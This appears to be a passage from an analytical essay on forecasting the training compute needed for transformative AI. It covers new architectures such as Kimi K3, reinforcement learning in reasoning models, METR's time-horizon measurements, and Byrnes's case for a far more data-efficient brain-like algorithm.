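Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3, released in 2026, combines several of these designs. The newsletter erogol, summarising the developer's paper, reports that it is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active per token. It can take in a million tokens at once, and 69 of its 93 attention layers use linear attention. The research institute Ai2 has built a hybrid with 7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) says that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks.

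It is harder to know what is inside closed models. In 2023 Jonathan Frankle, then at the AI training company MosaicML, complained on the podcast Latent Space that most large laboratories had stopped saying much about their work.

Frankle has a public bet with Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, on whether transformers will last. *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market that mirrors the bet, gives the terms. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on 1 January 2027. Otherwise, Rush wins.

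Rush already expected to lose the bet in 2022. He said on the CS224U podcast that year that he had taken his side out of optimism about scientific exploration and interest in an early state-space model called S4. But he said that very large training runs make developers cautious, and that chip designers then build for the transformer, which makes other designs still harder to try. Frankle said on Latent Space that he was eager to collect on the bet.

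The bet was still open in early October 2026. Traders on Manifold gave Frankle's side a 64% chance in April 2026, although 19 forecasters on Metaculus had given a 98% chance in November 2025 on a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024).

Part of the uncertainty may be about what counts as a transformer. One commenter on Manifold reports asking Rush, who said he would count mixture-of-experts models if the experts are transformers. Rush was unsure about diffusion models. A hybrid like Kimi K3, which uses linear attention in three quarters of its attention layers, could be classified either way. One of Frankle's colleagues said the bet depends on the definition of attention, and Frankle answered that even a plain fully connected network is arguably a transformer with very simple attention.

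A compute forecast does not depend much on whether Frankle or Rush wins the bet. Frankle could win even if a new training recipe or learning signal made the old scaling law useless, and Rush could win because of a design that only halves the compute needed for training.

Rush's point about caution matters more for forecasters. If developers avoid using unfamiliar designs for large training runs, nobody will measure those designs' exponents at the scales where a difference would show. Tay and colleagues advised this caution after seeing how badly some designs scaled.

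### A twofold gain in both estimates

Suppose a new architecture needs half the compute of a transformer at every scale. The requirement in the Direct Approach, with the corrected constants, then falls from $2.8\times10^{32}$ to $1.4\times10^{32}$ FLOP. If compute budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, this brings the date forward by about six months. If the gain comes from using less compute per token, as it seems to in the xLSTM, the training run still needs $2.3\times10^{16}$ tokens, so the shortage of text is unchanged.

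The factor-of-two saving from cheaper attention would shrink as models get wider, unless they also process more tokens at a time. In a transformer of width $m$ that processes $T$ tokens at a time, attention adds a fraction of roughly $T/6m$ to the compute used by the rest of the network. Liu and Gore estimate that the best width for Chinchilla-style models is about 64 times the number of layers. With that shape, attention adds about 40% for a 7-billion-parameter transformer processing 8,192 tokens, the length in most of Beck and colleagues' runs. The model in the worked example has $2\times10^{15}$ parameters and would be about 220,000 wide, so attention would add less than 2% at 21,000 tokens. Linear attention could halve that model's compute only if the model processed about 1.3 million tokens at a time.

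The effect of a twofold efficiency gain on Cotra's estimate depends on which part of the calculation it changes. If it is applied to the final figure as algorithmic progress, it halves the compute requirement. If it instead cuts her tenfold allowance for the architectures of 2020 to fivefold, the number of parameters also halves, and the requirement falls about 3.5-fold. But the gain raises the estimate if the new design does half as much computation per parameter and the computation per second stays at the level of the brain. Her formula then gives a model with twice as many parameters, which needs 74% more data.

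### A sparse model in both estimates

Mixture-of-experts models make this problem much larger. Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. A dense model does about two operations per parameter in each pass, while Kimi K3 does about 0.075. That is far below Cotra's range of 1 to 100 for typical networks.

The next table applies Kimi K3's ratio to her short-horizon anchor, using the central value of each input.

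| How a forecaster treats the sparse model | Total parameters | FLOP per subjective second | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense network, for comparison | $3\times10^{14}$ | $10^{16}$ | $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP |
| Brain-level computation, data set by total parameters | $8\times10^{15}$ | $10^{16}$ | $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP |
| Brain-level computation, data set by active parameters | $8\times10^{15}$ | $10^{16}$ | $2\times10^{32}$ FLOP |
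| Same total parameters as the dense network | $3\times10^{14}$ | $4\times10^{14}$ | $8\times10^{30}$ FLOP |

The highest and lowest results for the sparse model differ by a factor of about 370, although both use the same assumptions about the brain and the same horizon.

The highest figure is the least believable because it applies a data scaling law from dense networks to parameters that are idle most of the time. The lowest figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that a machine could match a person with $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per subjective second, which is within Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain but below his estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. The second is that a sparse network is as capable as a dense one with the same total number of parameters. This is generous, since a Switch model with 2 billion parameters had a higher loss in Tay and colleagues' experiments than a standard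 transformer with 738 million.

The Direct Approach works better for sparse models, because it needs only the loss a design reaches with a given amount of compute. But a forecaster cannot get that loss from the existing formula. With the corrected constants, the part of the excess loss due to limited model size is 0.023 if $N$ is Kimi K3's total parameter count and 0.071 if $N$ is its active parameter count. Even the smaller value is five times the entire excess loss that the worked example allows. Finding out which value is closer would require fitting a new scaling law to sparse models of many sizes.

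## Reasoning models and reinforcement learning on long tasks

Most leading models are still transformers or close relatives of them, but since 2024 developers have trained them differently. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI produced it by adding a stage of reinforcement learning, which uses a different learning signal, after the usual training on text. Cotra's formula has a term for such a stage, the effective horizon length, but the Direct Approach does not.

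### How a model learns from whole attempts

Training still begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Everything a developer does to the model afterwards is called post-training. In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer sets problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or programming tasks that come with tests. The model can write out its reasoning at any length up to a limit, and a program checks only the final answer. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

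Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up. The model attempts each maths problem 16 times, and the software compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for that problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The software then makes the tokens in the successful attempts slightly more probable and those in the failures slightly less. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

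Training a model to use tools works in much the same way, except that an attempt also contains actions. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. When fixing a program, the model may read files, change them and run tests many times before the checker evaluates the result. The single reward given at the end then applies to every step.

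### Where the compute goes

Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had taken about as much compute as pretraining.

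Reasoning models also take more compute to run. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares an early reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built from. The reasoning model could make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of this first generation, while the headline results took 30 times as much compute per answer. A compute requirement counts only training, so it leaves out the extra compute needed to run a model at a given level of ability.

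### What reasoning was worth

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this change, which is how many times as much pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. For one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating test score to pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the ordinary model's compute.

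On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 with high reasoning effort was estimated to be about 9 times ahead of GPT-4o. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

The tenfold gain comes partly from the new training and partly from longer answers. Ho and Berg separated the two effects using a Claude model that can answer with or without extended thinking. They found that each contributed about equally, which means roughly threefold each because the contributions multiply. Ord attributes more of the gain to longer answers, because the training improved this model's scores only slightly at a fixed answer length. But he also credits the training with making longer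 answers useful, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. Ho and Berg also left out other improvements in pretraining, and they warn that their estimate of the gain may be too low as a result. The gain also varies by task. One Claude model's gain was four times larger on competition maths than on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the tests in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing a photograph's location.

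The figure of ten is therefore one value of the gain function, measured near the scale of GPT-4o and mostly on questions with checkable answers. A forecaster can't tell from it whether the gain at $10^{32}$ FLOP would be one, ten or a thousand.

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more than the last. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Reasoning methods help to explain the drop, because they can reduce the pretraining needed for a given performance. In Epoch's illustration, which uses round numbers, if they reduce it tenfold, a developer can spend 20 million dollars on pretraining and 2 million on post-training, and match a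 model with 200 million dollars of pretraining and conventional post-training.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time and did not yet know how to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch counts only the final training run and thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. It also expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

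In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period, but these models were not always the best. A forecaster who ranked models by training compute alone would have misjudged the ability of several of them.

### Why loss stops summarising ability

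The scaling law predicts a model's loss at the end of pretraining, so it does not account for anything done afterwards. If o1 and GPT-4o share a pretrained network, they have the same pretraining loss, even though their test scores differ by as much as a ninefold increase in compute would explain. Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not capture this difference, because reinforcement learning does not train the model to predict text.

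A trained model's performance can also vary widely with how much computation it uses per answer. OpenAI's first charts for o1 show its score on a maths competition rising from roughly 20% to 80% as that computation grows 100-fold, with no change in the model's parameters.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models without written reasoning and finds that leading ones, such as GPT-5.5, succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. That length has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. With reasoning and tools, comparable models handle software tasks that take people many hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between these times is not a clean measure of what reasoning adds. Still, much of what these models can do seems to depend on work they do after reading the question, which pretraining loss does not measure.

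### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues made the first large study of how reinforcement learning scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of it on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of 1,000 unseen maths problems that the model solved, and fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score at the start, $A$ the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. Their best recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with an error of about 0.02. To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores fell close to the fitted curve.

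$B$ measures how quickly such a run approaches its ceiling as compute increases. Going from a tenth of the possible gain to nine tenths takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute. In the 16,000-hour experiments, $B$ was about 2 for ScaleRL, which implies a factor of about nine. Beyond that point, extra compute adds very little unless the developer raises the ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise the performance ceiling. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning and larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, though both slowed early progress. A larger, mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that model had used.

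Other choices, such as how to average the scores, mostly changed how fast the model reached the ceiling. Some recipes that performed better at small budgets had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared recipes only at small budgets could have picked the worse one.

For a compute forecast, a ceiling matters more than a change in exponent. If a task requires a score of 0.8 and the recipe's ceiling is 0.61, no amount of compute is enough, so the compute saved by switching to a better recipe is undefined. But this ceiling applies to one model trained with one recipe on repeated passes through one collection of maths problems, not to reinforcement learning in general.

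The shape of the curve is also uncertain. A later paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), compares this formula with a simpler one, in which the score rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Both fit the observed runs almost perfectly. The flattening appears only late in training, beyond most compute budgets, so researchers cannot locate the ceiling from early data. For maths, both formulas predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting. Predictions for coding and planning were less consistent because the training was noisier.

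A forecast of transformative AI has to extrapolate much further than twofold. If each GPU in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues had sustained $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a high rate for this kind of training, the run would have used about $3.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. That is more than seven orders of magnitude below the lowest of Cotra's neural network anchors. Khatri and colleagues also left training on long tasks with tools to future work, though this kind of training matters most for the horizon.

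### One bit at the end of a long task

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord explains why he expects reinforcement learning to scale badly on long tasks. In pretraining, every token provides new information. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and even late in training, when the model can already guess most of the text, a token still provides perhaps 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit.

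| Training | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 16 bits |
| Most of pretraining | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits |

An attempt provides a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90% it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% only 0.08. Training a fairly reliable model to be very reliable therefore takes a lot of compute.

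Ord concedes that this is only a limit on what a model could learn, and that partial credit for unfinished work could supply more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works helps a programmer more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty website comment, and most of pretraining goes toward predicting text like that comment.

The loss of information grows with the length of the task. If an attempt is ten times longer and still ends in a single reward, each token provides a tenth as much information. A constant loss would cause only a limited error in a forecast, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its slope.

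Ord's estimate of the slope comes from OpenAI's charts. For o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the maths score from about 33% to 66%, half the improvement that 100 times more thinking brought. Matching that improvement would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times more thinking is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining. From these figures, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to equal one step between GPT generations.

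Such growth was affordable while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the training budget. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before growth stopped being cheap.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the slope because the o1 charts have few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis. Better training methods also steepen the curve. ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of GRPO, a common earlier method, although this comparison was at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it cost so little.

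The disagreement is large when measured in equivalent pretraining compute. By Ord's rule, tripling reinforcement learning compute helps about as much as increasing pretraining compute by 44%. In its piece on GPT-5, Epoch judged that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Both could be right about different periods, because Epoch was describing the first gains from a new method and Ord was describing gains over a longer range of scaling.

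The evidence on running costs favours Epoch. An OpenAI model from April 2025 used roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while one from December used only 5 million. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. This weakens Ord's claim that reasoning brings a lasting cost burden, but it does not show how much reinforcement learning the next level of ability will need.

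### METR's time horizon since 2024

The best-known record of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to this human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

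METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these values, which METR later adjusted after finding a mistake in its curve fitting:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

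The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 a year and the last by about 17. Part of this difference depends on the choice of tasks, because METR's previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024.

METR published new results in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is still much faster than the long-run rate.

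METR has attached strong warnings to its latest values. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take at least eight hours, and the other times were estimates. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

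An independent check suggests that METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the hardest tasks would then look shorter than they are.

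The horizon does not measure how long a model can work by itself, or what share of a job it could do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, and models do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

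Ramez Naam makes this point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* using OpenAI's data on its own research work. In that data, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's chart would predict.

METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Ord had predicted something like this, arguing that reinforcement learning deepens the skills developers train but adds less breadth than pretraining did. Two tasks are weak evidence, but the results are consistent with the tests on which Ho and Berg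 found no gain.

### Did reasoning models cause the faster pace?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) argues that AI capabilities probably did accelerate. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability, including METR's time horizon, and judged the curves by how well they predicted the performance of later models. For three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

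The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. That would fit Epoch's explanation, though the record before reasoning models is only about a year long. The three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and maths, where a checker can supply the reward.

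Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in Epoch's broad index of ability to April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's series to October 2024. The first date is five months before OpenAI announced o1. A fitted turning point can easily be off by a few months, but the acceleration may have had an earlier cause. Epoch also acknowledges that longer thinking, heavier reinforcement learning and written reasoning arrived at nearly the same time, so the data cannot separate their effects.

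The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* is more sceptical. It argues that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so two measures that speed up together may share the same distortion. The tests without written reasoning offer some evidence against this. The horizon on those tests has kept doubling about once a year, so the speed-up seems concentrated where reasoning and tools help.

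The faster pace may not last, even if reasoning models caused it. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests that developers are scaling methods that are expensive to scale but started from a very low base. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. The time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, so there is no clear sign of the slowdown yet.

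By then, however, AI's help with research may also have been driving progress. METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and that METR credited AI's help with research for most of the change. If so, this help could have hidden a decline in the returns to reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't examine this closely because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, as Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

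### The Direct Approach without a term for reinforcement learning

With the corrected scaling law, the Direct Approach's requirement is $2.8\times10^{32}$ FLOP. Dividing it by Ho and Berg's factor of ten, to get $2.8\times10^{31}$ FLOP, would mix two different measures. The factor of ten is a gain in test scores, and the requirement is the compute needed for a certain loss. Reinforcement learning has not been shown to help a model reach that loss, so the requirement does not change on the method's own terms.

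GPT-5 can do much longer tasks than its pretraining loss would imply. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, as Ord believes, it took around $10^{26}$ FLOP, and GPT-5 probably took less. For $10^{26}$ FLOP, the corrected formula gives an excess loss of 0.062. A human judge with the usual slowdown of 53 would need about 1,500 tokens, or roughly two pages, to recognise such a model's text. The Direct Approach would therefore support inferring competence only on work of up to about two pages. Yet GPT-5 completes half of the METR software tasks that take people three and a half hours.

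This is consistent with the approach as Barnett and Besiroglu stated it, because they claimed only that passing for human is sufficient for competence, not that it is necessary. The compute requirement still holds as an upper bound under the same conditions as before, since a developer could still train a model by pretraining alone. It is no longer justified as a best guess for models trained in the current way, because it leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for thinking at the time of use.

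### The effective horizon length in practice

Cotra's formula can represent reinforcement learning on long tasks through the effective horizon length, and her median ranges from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP depending on that length. In 2020 nobody had trained a language model on long tasks at scale, so she had to leave the range that wide.

Current training gives some idea of the horizon, which depends on how often a model gets feedback while learning. METR's time horizon instead measures the tasks a trained model can do. Cotra counts three or four words as one subjective second for a language model. If a token is three quarters of a word, an attempt of 10,000 tokens lasts about 36 subjective minutes, and one of a million tokens lasts about two and a half subjective days. Both fall within her medium-horizon range.

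It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the medium anchor is correct. The anchor assumes that the model needs its full number of data points, $1{,}700\,P^{0.8}$, at that horizon. We can test this on a model with a trillion parameters, which is Ord's rough figure for GPT-4. At 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, Cotra's formula gives

| One useful signal every | Horizon | Training compute |
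|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.2 seconds | $4\times10^{25}$ FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 36 minutes | $4\times10^{29}$ FLOP |
| Million tokens | 2.5 days | $4\times10^{31}$ FLOP |

The first row is close to the amount of compute developers use for training. Ord's figures for GPT-4, a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, give $6\times10^{25}$ FLOP by the usual $6ND$ rule. The other rows are thousands to hundreds of thousands of times higher, and no developer has trained a model at that scale. Models have nevertheless learned to complete tasks that take people hours.

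They could do so because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps with batches of 2,048 prompts. Even at 16 attempts per prompt, that is about 240 million attempts. Under Cotra's data law, a model of that size would need $1.4\times10^{11}$ data points, around 600 times more. At one bit each, 240 million attempts carry at most 30 megabytes of information, whereas the text used to pretrain GPT-4 carried nearly 4 terabytes by Ord's figures. Pretraining had already supplied most of what the model needed, and the model learned how to use it through reinforcement learning on long attempts.

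Cotra allowed for this possibility when she discussed how well short-horizon skills transfer to long ones. The evidence so far suggests that they transfer very well, at least for software and maths. If a developer divides compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggests for Grok 4, nearly all the useful signals still come from single tokens. The average experience per signal only doubles, to about 0.4 subjective seconds. For Cotra's brain-sized model that gives

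$$10^{16} \times 0.43 \times 6.5\times10^{14} \approx 3\times10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is slightly below her short-horizon median and more than seven orders of magnitude below the long-horizon one.

The main objection is that today's long tasks are the easy ones to train on, because a program can check them. It may take months or years to find out whether a choice of research direction was right, and nobody has yet trained a model on many such outcomes. METR's tests of judgement suggest that skill on checkable tasks does not fully carry over to tasks that need judgement. If transformative AI depends on such judgement, the top of Cotra's range is still possible.

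Long horizons need not make training take much more compute, however, if the model needs only a few long attempts. A million attempts of one subjective year each would take the brain-sized model $3\times10^{29}$ FLOP, a tenth of the total above. 240 million such attempts would take about $8\times10^{31}$ FLOP, and the full $6.5\times10^{14}$ data points would take $2\times10^{38}$. The choice between the anchors therefore depends more on how many long tasks a model has to practise than on how long the longest task is. For software and maths, that number has turned out to be far smaller than Cotra's data law implies, but it is unknown for work that needs judgement.

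### Missing figures for the models of 2026

Checking either estimate against the latest models requires knowing how much compute went into training them. There seems to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, or for the other leading closed models of that year. Even for GPT-5, Epoch only compares training compute with GPT-4.5's and gives no firm total. METR's finding about Anthropic concerns the growth of training compute, not its amount.

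Developers who publish a compute total would also need to define what it includes. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should then count towards the small one. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, including failed ones, and a developer could reuse the successful attempts to train its next model. Until developers publish totals and say what they include, outsiders can track the growing abilities of closed models from month to month but cannot tell how many FLOP each improvement took.

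## A hypothetical learner as efficient as the brain

Transformers, xLSTMs and reasoning models all learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People need much less experience, so some researchers expect someone to eventually find an algorithm that reaches human ability from about a lifetime of experience. If so, compute requirements extrapolated from today's models could be far too high. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, makes this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025).

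### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes believes that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout, in about 100 million similar units, and has to learn nearly everything it knows. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this view with a rival one, that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms in which learning plays a smaller part. But Byrnes's argument does not require the cortex to be uniform. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome, and it has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple algorithm with human abilities exists, although nobody yet knows how it works.

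His next premise is that language models lack such an algorithm and will not reach human ability no matter how much developers scale them up. People can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence, while language models still need human help. Byrnes thinks the models get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, which quickly brings them to what people already know but not much further. Children rely less on imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language created one, and Byrnes doubts that a model trained without any grammatical text would do the same.

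This premise is the weakest part of the argument, because Byrnes states it without defending it and expects events to settle it soon. The obvious objection is that developers now use reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In a 2026 post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues that LLMs' capabilities still come mostly from imitation. The tiny amount of information in the rewards, described in the previous section, gives this claim some support. But even a little information can improve a model considerably if the model learns from it when to use the abilities it already has.

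If both premises hold, Byrnes expects the new algorithm to need about a thousandth of the training compute that leading language models used in 2022. He takes GPT-4's $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP as the comparison, so his estimate is about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the compute used to train GPT-3. He considers today's scaling laws irrelevant to such an algorithm, and points out that even LSTMs and transformers have different scaling curves.

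### From the brain to one graphics card

Two years earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes had estimated how fast a computer would have to be to run, not train, an AI as good at science as John von Neumann. He started from Carlsmith's count of signals crossing synapses, chose the lower values of $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ per second, and allowed one FLOP per signal.

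Byrnes would then cut the total by perhaps another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not have to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He admits that he gives no justification for the size of this cut. He treats $10^{14}$ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can do about $8\times10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and he gives a 75% chance that one card is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed.

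For training, he compares the computation an engineer's brain does in twenty years of growing up with what it does in one year on the job, a ratio of about 20. He quotes Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio could be several hundred million for AI, and has no good explanation for the difference.

Twenty years at $10^{14}$ FLOP/s come to $6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, about three times Byrnes's later figure of $2\times10^{22}$, which is close enough for estimates this rough. His suggestion that a single gaming card could do the training in "many months" is harder to reconcile with the later figure, because the card would need over seven years at full speed. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and finish in a couple of weeks. If each chip sustained $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the training would take 23 days.

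### Less data and less compute

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to nearly a million times as many.

A larger brain-like network would not close this gap if it followed today's scaling law. When a developer splits a compute budget in the best way, the shortage of data accounts for about half of the excess loss and the limited size of the model for the rest. An infinitely large model would have only the data part, so it could reach the same loss with less text. The saving is

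$$\frac{D_{\text{old}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

or 8.5-fold with the printed Chinchilla constants and 7-fold with the corrected ones. Patel rounds this to tenfold and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

The gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in data, because the brain does far more computation per word than GPT-4 does per token. By the age of 18, a brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s has done $5.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $3\times10^{15}$ for each of the 200 million words the person has encountered. If GPT-4 trained on ten trillion tokens, as Ord believes, it used $2\times10^{12}$ FLOP per token. On that estimate, it trained on 50,000 times as many words as a person encounters but used only 35 times as much compute. Byrnes's lower figure for the brain raises the compute ratio to 350.

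*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a reply to Byrnes, denies that the data gap points to a missing algorithm. It attributes much of the gap to comparing adults, who already know how the world works, with networks that start from nothing. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps people play a simple video game. Players usually finished it in under two minutes, but took over 20 when the researchers hid the visual cues that showed what the objects were.

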